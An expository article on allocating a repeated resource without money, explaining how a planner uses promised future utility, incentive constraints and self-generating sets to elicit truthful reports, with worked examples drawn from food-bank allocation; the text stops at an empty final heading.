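# Eliciting truthful reports without money: how a planner uses promises of future allocations

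## What is the allocation problem, and why do agents exaggerate when there is no money?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested people with private information. Leonid Hurwicz, who began the field in 1960, shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. Many of its best-known results rely on payments. For example, an auctioneer can learn what a painting is worth to bidders because a bidder who overstates its value may pay too much. A smaller literature in economics and operations research studies planners who may not charge anyone. Its central case is a planner who repeatedly allocates the same kind of resource to the same group. Such a planner can let a high claim today lower an agent's share later.

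Cases like this are common. Feeding America, the largest hunger charity in the United States, distributes truckloads of donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* (Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun, 2019) mentions processor time and memory in shared computing, office conference rooms, and some medical resources. In each case, the agents know how much the resource is currently worth to them but the planner does not, and charging for it would be awkward or inappropriate.

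### The model

In each round, a planner has one indivisible resource, such as a truckload of pasta or an hour on a scientific instrument, that it can give to one of n agents. Agent i's utility for the resource in round t, uᵢ(t), lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, and only agent i observes it. Each agent sends the planner a report vᵢ(t), which may differ from uᵢ(t). After receiving the reports, the planner chooses a lottery in which agent i wins the resource with probability pᵢ(t). The probabilities add up to at most 1, so the planner may also keep the resource. Everyone then sees the reports and the allocation, and the next round begins.

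Utilities are independent across agents and across rounds. Each agent's utility follows the same distribution every time, and everyone knows the distributions, though nobody knows a future utility in advance. The planner commits to a rule at the start, covering every later round and every possible sequence of reports, and cannot go back on it. Planner and agents share a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which is the weight of next round's utility relative to this round's. An agent wants to maximise

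(1 − γ) × the expected value of [ u(1)p(1) + γ u(2)p(2) + γ² u(3)p(3) + … ].

The factor 1 − γ turns the discounted total into an average per round. An agent who won a resource worth 1 in every round would have a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Multiplying by 1 − γ brings this back to 1, so a long stream of rounds can be compared with a single round.

Balseiro and colleagues use this model for utilities with a smooth spread of values. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024) allows any bounded distribution, including ones with only a few possible values.

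Assuming that utilities are independent across rounds and across agents is a simplification, and food banks don't fit either assumption well. An Idaho food bank with a warehouse full of potatoes this week will probably still have most of them next week, so its utilities persist from round to round. Shocks can also affect many agents at once. In late 2025, a government shutdown disrupted the programmes that usually supply baby formula, and food banks across the network went looking for it at the same time (KBIA, *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks*, 2025). Independence makes the problem look the same at the start of every round, and most of the theory depends on that.

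The benchmark for any rule is the first-best allocation, which gives the resource each round to the agent with the highest true utility. A planner who could see every utility would choose this allocation. Its welfare is the expected value of the largest of the n utilities.

The running example has two agents, each with a utility drawn independently and uniformly from [0,1]. The larger of the two utilities falls below x with probability x², so its average is 2/3. First-best welfare is therefore 2/3 per round, or 1/3 for each agent. A planner who ignores the reports and tosses a coin, or always picks the same agent, gets an average of 1/2. Using the reports can therefore raise welfare by at most 1/6 per round.

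### What it means for agents to be truthful

A rule is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting its true utility when the others do the same. Hurwicz's original 1972 definition was stricter and required truthful reporting to be the best choice whatever the others report. The later Bayesian definition, used in work on repeated allocation, requires truthful reporting to be best only on average over the other agents' utilities, which gives the planner more rules to choose from.

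With many rounds, the condition has to hold at every point. The standard notion is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires that after every possible history, even an unexpected one, each agent's strategy from then on is the best reply to the others', given beliefs consistent with what it has seen. A Nash equilibrium allows unreasonable behaviour after an unexpected event. Under the stronger notion, an agent who lied last month must still do best by telling the truth today. Beliefs often make such equilibria hard to handle, but they cause little trouble in this model because reports and allocations are public and old utilities have no bearing on new ones. Agents therefore need not guess what the others did or why.

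A planner loses nothing by considering only truthful rules, because a truthful rule can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any other rule, including rules that use bids, points or negotiation. This result is called the revelation principle, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to the Nobel prize, gives a short proof. Suppose that under some rule an agent with utility 0.4 would choose to claim 0.9. The planner can write a new rule that treats a report of 0.4 as the old rule treated a claim of 0.9, and treats every other report as the old rule treated the claim an agent with that utility would have chosen. Lying under the new rule gains the agent nothing, because any false report has the same effect as a claim it could have made under the old rule and chose not to. So if no truthful rule reaches a certain level of welfare, no other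 rule does either.

The revelation principle guarantees that truth-telling is an equilibrium, but there may be other, worse equilibria. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, showed that the principle can fail in multistage games under a demanding equilibrium concept, but that it holds when agents have private information and take no hidden actions, as is the case here. Their proof covers games with finitely many rounds and finitely many possible utilities. Researchers also rely on the principle in the allocation model, which has infinitely many rounds and often a continuum of utilities.

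### What payments would do, and why planners rule them out

With money, the classic solution is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each agent pays the loss that its presence causes the others. For a single resource this is the second-price auction, in which the highest reporter wins and pays the second-highest report. The price does not depend on the winner's own report, so a false report can only change whether the agent wins. An agent with utility 0.4 facing a rival who reports 0.7 could win by claiming 0.9, but it would pay 0.7 for something worth 0.4 to it and lose 0.3. Understating can only make an agent lose a resource it would have won for less than its value. A planner who runs this auction every round therefore reaches the first-best allocation every round. In the running example the winner pays 1/3 on average, and because the payment is only a transfer, welfare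 is the full 2/3.

Objections to charging vary with the setting. For computer systems, Hartline and Roughgarden, in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, call payments unpopular, undesirable or technologically infeasible. A deeper problem for food banks is that the agent willing to pay most in an auction is the one with the greatest need only if money is equally easy for everyone to come by. Prendergast (2016), an economist who helped redesign Feeding America's system, explains in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* that food banks would have had to pay with money they had raised, and that those in the poorest areas may be the least able to raise it. Real prices might well have sent food away from the hungriest places. The charity eventually adopted an artificial currency that food banks can spend only on food in its own auctions.

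Instead of charging money, a planner could make agents wait, fill in paperwork or run useless computations. Hartline and Roughgarden call this money burning, since nobody benefits from what the agents give up. It discourages false claims, but it reduces welfare by the amount given up. If the two agents of the running example took part in a second-price auction and the payments were destroyed, welfare would be 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is worse than a coin toss. Hartline and Roughgarden prove that no such scheme beats a plain lottery when utilities are uniform, or for a wide class of other distributions without heavy tails. These schemes are worthwhile when utilities are usually modest but occasionally very large, because finding the right agent then matters much more.

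### Why a single round fails

If the auction has no payment but the highest report still wins, both agents in the example report 1 whatever their true utilities are. The planner breaks the tie with a coin flip, and welfare is 1/2. If only one of them reports honestly, the other wins every time. Welfare is still 1/2, but the honest agent gets nothing.

No allocation rule can solve this problem in a single round. Let P(v) be an agent's chance of winning if it reports v, averaged over what the other agents might report. If the agent's utility from winning is u, its expected utility from that report is u × P(v). If one report gives a higher chance of winning than another, every agent with a positive utility prefers it, whether that utility is 0.01 or 0.99. Truthful reporting therefore requires P to be the same for all positive reports. The planner can distinguish only agents whose utility is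 exactly zero, because they do not care whether they win. Blanchard and Jaillet write that utility reports then carry virtually no information.

The planner can still use the reports. A rule could give the resource to the first agent when both reports fall on the same side of 1/2, and to the second agent when they fall on opposite sides. Each agent then wins half the time whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by lying, but welfare is again 1/2. If utilities are never exactly zero, total welfare under a truthful one-round rule is the sum over agents of P times the agent's average utility, and the P's add up to at most 1. The planner therefore does best by always giving the resource to the agent with the highest average utility, as Balseiro and colleagues conclude for the one-round case.

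Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result in the 1970s for a far more general setting. When there are three or more possible outcomes and preferences are unrestricted, the only rule under which telling the truth is always an agent's best choice is a dictatorship, in which one agent chosen beforehand gets its way.

In the running example, one-round reporting loses a quarter of first-best welfare. The loss grows with more agents, because first-best welfare for n agents with uniform values is n/(n + 1), while the blind allocation still yields 1/2. In the worst case the loss is much larger, since a lottery among n agents guarantees only 1/n of first-best welfare. Hartline and Roughgarden report that no rule without payments of any kind does significantly better across all possible utilities.

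Agents in this set-up overstate their values because winning is free. When a group has to share the cost of something they all use, users may instead understate their values in the hope that others will pay. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) studies that problem.

In *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, Salamat and Sinclair (2026) study a related problem, in which a planner divides a stock among agents who report their own demands. In their numerical experiments, tolerating some exaggeration and ignoring the agents' incentives could lead to substantially worse results than using rules that keep the agents truthful.

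Before 2005, Feeding America allocated food without a way to elicit how strongly each food bank needed it. The charity ranked food banks by a formula based on poverty and population, and offered each load to the one furthest below its share, which could accept or refuse. Food banks got only about a fifth of their food this way on average, and headquarters knew little about what else they had in stock. Prendergast describes how a refused load, with few exceptions, counted against the food bank as if it had accepted. Even a load of little use was therefore worth taking, so headquarters couldn't tell from an acceptance whether the need was urgent or slight.

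### When one round is enough

Blanchard and Jaillet identify all the exceptions. One is dominance, where some agent's utility is always at least as high as everyone else's, so the planner gives that agent the resource every time and needs no reports.

The other is a strict ranking with gaps. The top agent's utility is either zero or above a threshold that no lower-ranked agent's utility exceeds. The second agent's is either zero or within a band just below that threshold, and so on down to the last agent, whose utility can be anywhere from zero to the bottom of the band above. The planner offers the resource to the highest-ranked agent that reports a positive utility, or to the last agent if there is none. Suppose the first agent's utility is 0 half the time and otherwise uniform between 0.6 and 1, while the second's is uniform between 0 and 0.6. The rule yields ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.55,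 which is the first-best. Ignoring reports would yield at most 0.4. The simplest instance is a resource that each agent either needs or does not, with every need equally strong.

These cases work because the planner never has to know how large a positive utility is. First-best allocation normally requires an agent's chance of winning to rise with its utility. In the running example, an agent with utility u should win with probability u, since that is how often the other agent's utility is lower. But truthfulness in one round requires the chance of winning to be the same for every positive utility. Both conditions can hold for an agent only if no rival's utility can fall strictly between that agent's lowest and highest positive utilities, or if the planner can ignore the agent because someone else always values the resource at least as much.

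The ranking case is also fragile because it depends on an agent with nothing to gain reporting that truthfully. If the first agent's value of zero becomes 0.01, it prefers winning to not winning and will claim the resource in every round. The best truthful one-round rule then yields about 0.405, while the first-best stays close to 0.55. To recover the difference, the planner has to penalize high claims, and without money it can only do so by giving the agent less of the resource in later rounds.

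## How can a promise about the future do the work of a payment?

Giving an agent less later deters a false claim today only if the agent would lose at least as much from the reduction as it would gain from the lie. *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) illustrates this with one agent and two rounds. In each round, the resource is worth either 3 or 1 to the agent, with equal probability, and supplying it costs the planner 9/4. The planner therefore wants to supply it only when it is worth 3. With money, the planner could charge 9/4, and the agent would buy the resource only when it was worth 3.

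Without money, the planner can let the agent either take the resource today and get nothing tomorrow, or pass today and receive tomorrow's resource with probability 1/2. In the simplest version of the example, tomorrow's utility does not depend on today's, so tomorrow's resource is worth 2 on average and passing is worth 1. An agent with a utility of 3 takes the resource. An agent with a utility of 1 does equally well either way, and can be relied on to pass.

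The planner could have delivered the same expected value of 1 in other ways, such as a one-in-four chance of the resource in each of two later rounds. The agent would have made the same choice today, because it cares only about the expected value of its future allocations. The method for longer problems relies on this fact.

### One number in place of a history

A rule for infinitely many rounds has to specify an allocation after every possible sequence of reports. With two agents, the planner has received 20 reports by the start of round 11, and each could have been any number between 0 and 1. Balseiro and colleagues point out that the number of possible histories grows too fast to find the best rule by examining them all. They replace the history with one number per agent, the promised utility Uᵢ, which is the utility agent i can expect from the current round onwards, averaged per round.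 An agent with a promised utility of 0.3 expects to do as well as if it received 0.3 in every round forever.

The planner can replace the whole history with one number per agent, the utility that agent has been promised. Suppose a truthful rule promises each agent a utility of 0.3 after two different histories. In one, agent 1 made a large claim early and small claims since; in the other, both agents made middling claims throughout. The rule may continue differently after each history, but the planner can change it to continue after the second exactly as it does after the first. Each agent still expects 0.3 from that point, so no agent has a new reason to lie in an earlier round. The agents also remain truthful afterwards, since they were truthful under the continuation that the planner copied. Welfare is the sum of the agents' utilities, so it does not change either.

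This argument relies on several features of the model. Agents maximise expected utility, so they don't care how a given expected value is spread over later rounds. The planner cannot go back on the rule, so agents can count on the promise. Utilities are independent from round to round, so an agent's past utilities don't affect what it expects from a given plan.

That last step would fail if utilities persisted, as those of food banks do. A food bank that overstates its need for potatoes this week will probably need few next week either, so a plan that delivers potatoes next week is worth less to it than to a food bank that made the same claim honestly. A single number cannot describe the plan's value to both. Balseiro and colleagues explain that the planner would then also have to track a "threat utility", the value of the plan to an agent that has lied, and that this could make the problem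 much larger. Guo and Hörner study an agent whose utility persists, building on a method that Ana Fernandes and Christopher Phelan published in 2000 for such cases.

Economists first used promised utility to study employment and insurance. *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (Spear and Srivastava, 1987) studies a principal who repeatedly employs an agent whose effort is hidden. It shows that the best contract takes the same form in every period once the agent's expected discounted utility is the state variable, the quantity that carries everything relevant from one period to the next. This reduces a problem with infinitely many periods to a one-period problem. In the same year, Edward Green applied a similar idea to a person who wants insurance against swings in an income that nobody else can see. *Income Fluctuations and Asymmetric Information* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) shows that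 under the same kind of insurance contract, the insured person's promised utility eventually falls without limit.

The approach is now standard in macroeconomics. *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets* (Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin, 2016) sets it out in three steps: applying the revelation principle, checking only lies told in a single round, and using promised utilities as the state variable.

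It is enough to check single lies, because if no agent ever gains from lying once and then telling the truth, no agent gains from a longer series of lies. An agent that plans to lie in rounds 1, 4 and 9, for example, loses nothing by telling the truth in round 9 instead. Round 4 is then its last lie, so the same reasoning applies there, and then to round 1. Lying forever does not help either, because discounting makes the gains from lies in the distant future negligible.

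### What the planner must satisfy in each round

The planner starts each round with a list of promised utilities, U = (U₁, …, Uₙ), and needs two functions. The allocation rule pᵢ(v | U) gives agent i's probability of winning when the agents report v = (v₁, …, vₙ). The continuation promise Wᵢ(v | U) gives the promised utility that agent i carries into the next round after those reports. In the next round, the planner uses W as the new U and applies the same two functions.

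The promise-keeping constraint links the current promise to what the agent receives:

Uᵢ = E[ (1 − γ) uᵢ pᵢ(u | U) + γ Wᵢ(u | U) ].

The expectation E is over all the agents' utilities this round, which they report truthfully. The product uᵢpᵢ is agent i's utility from the current round. It has a weight of 1 − γ because, in average units, one round is that fraction of the whole future. All later rounds together have the remaining weight, γ.

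The promise works like a debt. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the planner owes an agent 0.3. If the current round gives the agent a utility of 1/3 on average, it reduces the debt by 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033, to 0.267. Because the agent has to wait a round for the rest, the planner must promise 0.267/0.9 = 0.296 from the next round on.

The constraint is an equality, so the planner may not deliver more than it promised. Doing so would undo the incentives of the previous round. If a high claim lowered an agent's promise to 0.26 but the planner gave it 0.3 anyway, the agent would have lost nothing by making the claim. That agent and the others would take this into account in later reports.

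The second constraint is incentive compatibility. As in the one-round case, Pᵢ(v) is agent i's average chance of winning with a report of v. Let Wᵢ(v) be its continuation promise, averaged in the same way over the other agents' utilities. These are the interim allocation and the interim promise. For every true utility u and every possible report v, the rule must satisfy

(1 − γ) u Pᵢ(u) + γ Wᵢ(u) ≥ (1 − γ) u Pᵢ(v) + γ Wᵢ(v).

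The left side is what the agent expects if it tells the truth, and the right side is what it expects if it reports v instead. The true utility u appears on both sides because a lie changes the chance of winning and the promise, but not what the resource is worth. The agent's earlier reports do not appear, so the same constraint covers agents that have lied before.

The planner must also be able to deliver any W it promises. Without this limit, the two constraints above would be easy to satisfy.

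### The allocation rule determines the promise

Once the planner has chosen who gets the resource, only one interim promise makes the agents truthful, so the planner doesn't have to search for a pair of functions, p and W, that fit together. Roger Myerson used the underlying argument in 1981 to find the auctions that raise the most revenue, and Balseiro and colleagues apply it to promises. The derivation below concerns a single agent, so it leaves out the subscript i.

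Let S(u) be the expected utility of a truthful agent whose utility is u this round:

S(u) = (1 − γ) u P(u) + γ W(u).

Now take two possible utilities, a lower one u and a higher one v. If an agent with utility v reported u, it would have the same chance of winning and the same promise as an honest agent with utility u, but would value winning more by v − u. It would therefore get S(u) + (1 − γ)(v − u)P(u). Truthfulness requires that this be no more than S(v). The same reasoning applied to an agent with utility u that reports v gives a limit in the other direction. Together they give

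(1 − γ)(v − u) P(u) ≤ S(v) − S(u) ≤ (1 − γ)(v − u) P(v).

One consequence is that P(u) cannot exceed P(v), so a higher report must never reduce the chance of winning. Also, when u and v are very close, both limits are almost the same, and dividing by v − u shows that S rises with the agent's utility at the rate (1 − γ)P(u). This is known as the envelope argument. A slightly higher utility also changes the agent's best report, but a small change near the best report makes almost no difference to the agent, so the only effect left is the direct one, that winning is worth slightly more.

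Adding up these small increases from 0 to u gives

S(u) = S(0) + (1 − γ) ∫₀ᵘ P(x) dx.

This expression for S must agree with the definition of S. Setting the two equal and solving for the promise gives

γ W(v) = S(0) − (1 − γ) [ v P(v) − ∫₀ᵛ P(x) dx ].

The only unknown is S(0), the expected utility of an agent with no use for the resource this round. Promise keeping settles it, because the average of S(u) over all possible utilities has to equal U. If A stands for the average of ∫₀ᵘ P(x) dx over the agent's possible utilities u, then S(0) = U − (1 − γ)A. The interim promise is therefore

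W(v) = (1/γ) { U − (1 − γ) [ v P(v) − ∫₀ᵛ P(x) dx + A ] }.

Everything on the right comes from the allocation rule, the distribution of utilities and the promise that the planner already owes.

The bracket also shows how the promise depends on the report. The term vP(v) − ∫₀ᵛ P(x) dx equals ∫₀ᵛ [P(v) − P(x)] dx, which adds up how much more often a report of v wins than each lower report does. This sum is 0 when the report is 0 and never decreases as the report rises, so W never increases. When a higher report improves the agent's chance today, it also lowers the agent's promise. If P is the same for every report, W is constant too, because the planner ignores the reports and has nothing to penalize.

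The formula for W is necessary for truthful reporting, and it is also sufficient if P never falls as the report rises. Under these conditions, an agent with utility u that reports v instead loses (1 − γ) ∫ᵥᵘ [P(x) − P(v)] dx, which is never negative. When v is below u, P(x) − P(v) is zero or positive over the whole range. When v is above u, it is zero or negative, but the integral runs from the higher limit to the lower one, which reverses the sign.

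Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic mechanism design*, carries out the same derivation for repeated mechanisms with money. The allocation rule fixes the payments except for a constant, and a seller who wants revenue sets that constant so that the lowest type of buyer is just willing to take part. A planner without money cannot choose the constant, because it depends on what the planner promised in the previous round. Yoon also allows utilities to persist, which adds a term to the formula because a high utility today makes high utilities tomorrow more likely. That term is zero when utilities are independent across rounds.

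### One round in numbers

In the running example, let γ be 0.9, let the planner owe each agent 0.3, and let it give the resource to the agent with the higher report. If the other agent is truthful, a report of v wins with probability v, so P(v) = v and ∫₀ᵛ P(x) dx = v²/2. The bracketed cost of the report is v² − v²/2 = v²/2, and A, the average of u²/2, is 1/6. The formula becomes

W(v) = (0.3 − 0.1 × (v²/2 + 1/6)) / 0.9.

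An agent that reports 0 enters the next round with a promise of about 0.315, and an agent that reports 1 enters with about 0.259. A report of about 0.52 leaves the promise at 0.3, while lower reports raise it and higher reports reduce it.

The table shows what an agent whose true utility is 0.5 can expect from five possible reports. Today's gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × the chance of winning, and the value of the promise is 0.9 × W.

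| Report | Chance of winning | Promise W | Today's gain | Value of promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3148 | 0 | 0.2833 | 0.2833 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3113 | 0.0125 | 0.2802 | 0.2927 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3009 | 0.0250 | 0.2708 | 0.2958 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.2836 | 0.0375 | 0.2552 | 0.2927 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2593 | 0.0500 | 0.2333 | 0.2833 |

The total is highest at the true value. Reporting 1 wins the resource for certain, but the agent gives up exactly as much future utility as it gains, so it does no better than by reporting 0. In general, an agent with utility u that reports v loses 0.05 × (v − u)² compared with reporting truthfully. An agent therefore loses very little by lying slightly, or by guessing when it is slightly unsure of its own utility.

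The planner also keeps its promise on average. Each agent wins half the time and receives an average utility of 1/3 from the round, which contributes 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.0333. The average continuation promise is 0.2963, which contributes 0.9 × 0.2963 = 0.2667. The total is the promised 0.3.

It is only an average, though. An agent whose utility turns out to be 1 expects 0.1 + 0.2333 = 0.333 in total, while one whose utility turns out to be 0 expects 0.283. The planner cannot remove this difference without changing who gets the resource, because the envelope argument fixes how fast S must rise with the agent's utility.

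### How this compares with paying money

In this example, an agent that reports v gives up future utility worth v²/2 in this round's utility. This equals what an agent that bids v in a second-price auction expects to pay, ∫₀ᵛ x dx, where x is the other agent's bid. To convert this amount into a change in the promise, the planner multiplies it by (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1/9 here. Reporting 1 instead of 0 corresponds to an expected payment of 1/2, so it lowers the promise by 1/18, or about 0.056.

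The conversion factor shrinks as agents become more patient. When γ is 0.99, the difference between the promises after reports of 0 and 1 is about 0.005. The penalty is still worth half a unit of this round's utility, but the planner spreads it over many more future rounds.

The formula fixes only the average promise for each report, so the planner can still decide how an agent's promise depends on what the others report. The planner could copy the auction closely and reduce only the winner's promise, by 1/9 of the loser's report. It could also reduce the promise of anyone who makes a high claim, whether or not they win. Agents would report truthfully either way, but the choice matters because some combinations of promises are harder to deliver than others.

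The main difference between promises and money is that promises are harder to transfer from one agent to another. When a bidder pays a seller, the seller gains exactly what the bidder loses. In *From Equals to Despots*, Carrasco and Fuchs study groups that must repeatedly agree on a joint action without side payments, such as the members of a monetary union setting a common interest rate. They observe that promises about the future play a role similar to side payments but transfer utility only imperfectly, because the group has to change its later decisions to carry them out.

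Unlike a cash transfer, shifting utility between agents by changing who gets the resource loses some of it, even when the planner can see the true utilities. In the running example, suppose the planner starts from the first-best allocation and shifts utility from agent 1 to agent 2 by giving agent 1 the resource only when its utility is more than 1.25 times agent 2's. Agent 1 loses 0.067 per round and agent 2 gains 0.060, so a tenth of the transfer is lost. If agent 1 needs more than twice agent 2's utility to get the resource, it loses 0.167 and agent 2 gains 0.125, so a quarter is lost. If agent 1 never gets the resource, it loses 1/3 and agent 2 gains 1/6, so half is lost.

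Promises also have limits that payments do not. The worst the planner can do to an agent is never to give it the resource again, so a promise cannot be negative. If γ in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.9, agents would care much less about later rounds, and the formula would require an impossible promise of about −0.067 after a report of 1. At a starting promise of 0.3, this problem arises whenever γ is below 0.55. In those cases, the planner has to let the allocation depend less on the reports, which wastes some of the information in them. Promises have an upper limit too, since no agent can get more than 1/2 on average and the two together can never get more than first-best welfare. Balseiro and colleagues note that a planner with money can meet any nonnegative promise by paying the agent, which makes a truthful mechanism fairly easy to construct.

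Carrasco and Fuchs use the fact that promises are an imperfect substitute for payments to explain why the group in their setting cannot reach the first-best, however patient its members are. To take the best action in every period, the group would have to ignore members' current reports when making later decisions, and nothing would then stop members from exaggerating. But if members are patient, promises need to change only slightly from one period to the next, and the loss approaches zero as patience increases.

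There are exceptions when utility can move between agents without loss. Carrasco and Fuchs cite a model by Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell in which two firms secretly fix prices and cannot pay each other. In some states of the market, one firm can shift profits to the other without reducing their combined total. The firms can then earn the full monopoly profit, even though neither is perfectly patient.

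## Which promises can the planner keep?

The planner can always write down a promise W that makes the agents truthful, but it may be unable to deliver that promise later. Suppose, as in the earlier round, that γ is 0.9, the planner owes each agent 0.3 and the highest report wins. Suppose also that each agent's promise depends only on its own report. If both agents report 0, both promises rise to 0.315. They rise to 0.331 after a second such round and to 0.350 after a third. The planner then owes the two agents a total of 0.699 per round, but even the first-best allocation yields only 0.667. The planner also owes more than it can deliver if both agents report anything up to 0.2 three times in a row. Conversely, an agent that reports 1 six times in a row ends up with a promise below zero.

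A planner with money could use the first-best allocation and pay each agent the missing 0.016 per round. Without money, it has to avoid making promises it cannot keep, which requires a third constraint, deliverability. The planner chooses a set R of promises, and for every U in R and every combination of reports v, the new promises W(v | U) must also lie in R.

Promise keeping and incentive compatibility involve averages, so good and bad outcomes can offset each other, but deliverability has to hold ex post, after every combination of reports, however unlikely. Deliverability is also circular, because whether the planner can keep one promise depends on whether it can keep all the promises that might follow. A planner who only wants to start from (0.3, 0.3) still needs a rule for every promise it might later have to keep.

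### What the planner could deliver if it saw every utility

The full-information set contains every vector of average utilities that a planner who saw the true utilities could deliver. Each allocation rule p contributes one point, whose coordinate for agent i is the average of uᵢpᵢ(u). The planner can toss a weighted coin to choose between two rules, so the set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its points. Using different rules in different rounds therefore adds no points. No truthful rule can deliver a point outside this set, however patient the agents are.

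The no-information set contains the promises the planner can keep while ignoring the reports. The planner runs a fixed lottery in which agent i wins with probability pᵢ, so its expected utility is pᵢ times its average utility. In the running example, the set consists of every pair of nonnegative promises on or below the blind line U₁ + U₂ = 1/2. Blanchard and Jaillet note that if utilities are never exactly zero, the planner can achieve exactly this set when γ is 0, since reports are then useless.

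Because the full-information set is convex, every point on the frontier maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ for some pair of weights α₁ and α₂. This sum is the average of α₁u₁p₁ + α₂u₂p₂, so the planner can maximise it by giving the resource, for each pair of utilities, to the agent with the larger weighted utility.

Suppose agent 2 has the larger weight, and let k = α₂/α₁, which is at least 1. Agent 1 wins when u₁ is more than k times u₂. For a given u₁ this has probability u₁/k, so

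U₁ = ∫₀¹ u₁ × (u₁/k) du₁ = 1/(3k).

Agent 2 wins with probability ku₂ if u₂ is below 1/k, and always wins if u₂ is higher. Its average utility is therefore

U₂ = ∫₀^(1/k) k u₂² du₂ + ∫_(1/k)^1 u₂ du₂ = 1/(3k²) + 1/2 − 1/(2k²) = 1/2 − 1/(6k²).

Since 1/k = 3U₁, this becomes

U₂ = 1/2 − (3/2)U₁², for U₁ between 0 and 1/3.

When agent 1 has the larger weight, the two agents swap roles, and U₁ = 1/2 − (3/2)U₂² for U₁ between 1/3 and 1/2. The two halves of the curve meet at (1/3, 1/3), the first-best point.

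| Agent 1 wins if its utility is more than | U₁ | U₂ on the frontier | U₂ on the blind line | Total on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × agent 2's | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1.25 × agent 2's | 0.267 | 0.393 | 0.233 | 0.660 |
| 2 × agent 2's | 0.167 | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.625 |
| 4 × agent 2's | 0.083 | 0.490 | 0.417 | 0.573 |
| never | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The slope of this half of the frontier is −3U₁, so when the planner takes a small amount of utility from agent 1, agent 2 gains about 3U₁ times that amount and the rest is lost. When U₁ is 0.1, taking another 0.01 from agent 1 gives agent 2 only about 0.003.

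The frontier meets the blind line at (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), where one agent gets every resource and reports make no difference. The area under the blind line is 1/8 and the area under the frontier is 5/27, so the no-information set covers about two thirds of the full-information set. The planner can keep every promise in the no-information set by lottery. In the remaining third, the two agents' promised values add up to more than a coin toss would give them, and γ determines which of these promises the planner can keep.

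### Sets of promises that support themselves

In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) found a way to handle the circularity. They studied repeated games in which players observe one another's actions only imperfectly, as when cartel members cannot see each other's output. Balseiro and colleagues adapted the method to allocation without money.

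Suppose that, from the next round on, the planner can deliver any promise in some set R. Let B(R) be the set of promises the planner could then make today. A promise U belongs to B(R) if some allocation rule p and continuation promise W satisfy promise keeping and incentive compatibility, with W(v | U) in R for every v. The set R is self-generating if every promise in R is also in B(R), meaning the planner can keep each promise in R using only continuation promises from R.

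If a bounded set R is self-generating, the planner can keep every promise in it. Levin (2006) proves the corresponding result for repeated games in the lecture notes *Repeated Games II* by constructing the strategies round by round. In the allocation problem, the planner starts with a promise U in R and applies the p and W that support it. After the reports come in, its new promise is W, which is also in R, so the planner can repeat this step in every later round. In each round, promise keeping makes the utility delivered so far plus the discounted remaining promise equal U on average. With γ at 0.9, the remaining promise has a weight of only about 0.5% after 50 rounds, and that weight keeps shrinking towards zero, so the agents receive U in full on average. Each agent is truthful in every round because no single lie ever benefits the agent who tells it.

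The set of promises has to be bounded because otherwise a planner could put off delivery forever. With γ = 0.9, a planner who owes 0.3 and allocates nothing can promise 0.333 for the next round, then 0.370, and so on. Each step satisfies promise keeping, and since the promises don't depend on the reports, nobody has a reason to lie. But the agents never receive anything. Such schemes let the set of all nonnegative promises pass the self-generation test, even though the planner cannot keep most of those promises.

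The no-information set is the simplest useful example of a self-generating set. Suppose the planner has promised the agents (0.1, 0.3) in the running example. It gives the resource to agent 1 with probability 0.2 and to agent 2 with probability 0.6, keeps it otherwise, and leaves both promises unchanged. On average, agent 1 gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from the round and agent 2 gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, as promised. Reports have no effect, so the agents gain nothing by lying. This works for every promise in the set and for any γ, as Balseiro and colleagues point out.

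The full-information set, by contrast, is not self-generating in the running example, because the planner cannot keep the promise (1/3, 1/3). Keeping it would require the weighted average of today's utilities and the continuation promises to total 2/3. Today's utilities cannot total more than 2/3 on average, and neither can the continuation promises, so the continuation promises would have to total 2/3 after every combination of reports. Only (1/3, 1/3) has that total in the full-information set. The agents would therefore receive the same promise for the next round whatever they reported, and, as in the groups that Carrasco and Fuchs studied, nothing would stop them from exaggerating. Levin uses the same argument to explain why players in repeated games with imperfect monitoring generally cannot reach exact efficiency.

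The achievable set consists of all the promises that some truthful rule can deliver, and it is the largest bounded self-generating set. It is self-generating because any truthful rule can be split into its first round, which gives p, and the later rounds, which give W, the utilities that agents expect after each combination of reports. The rule that remains after those reports is also truthful, so each value of W is achievable. The achievable set is the largest such set because the planner can keep every promise in any bounded self-generating set, as shown above. Applying B to the achievable set returns the same set, so it is a fixed point of B.

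A promise never becomes harder to keep when agents become more patient. Pearce and colleagues proved this for their games, and a similar argument works here. Suppose a rule keeps the promise U when γ is 0.9, and agents then become more patient, so that γ is 0.95. Smaller penalties are now enough, so the planner can use the same allocation rule and move each continuation promise towards U, to about 47% of its previous distance. This keeps the incentives in the same proportion to today's stakes. The new promises lie between U and the old ones, and the achievable set is convex, so the planner can deliver them too.

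### What patience guarantees

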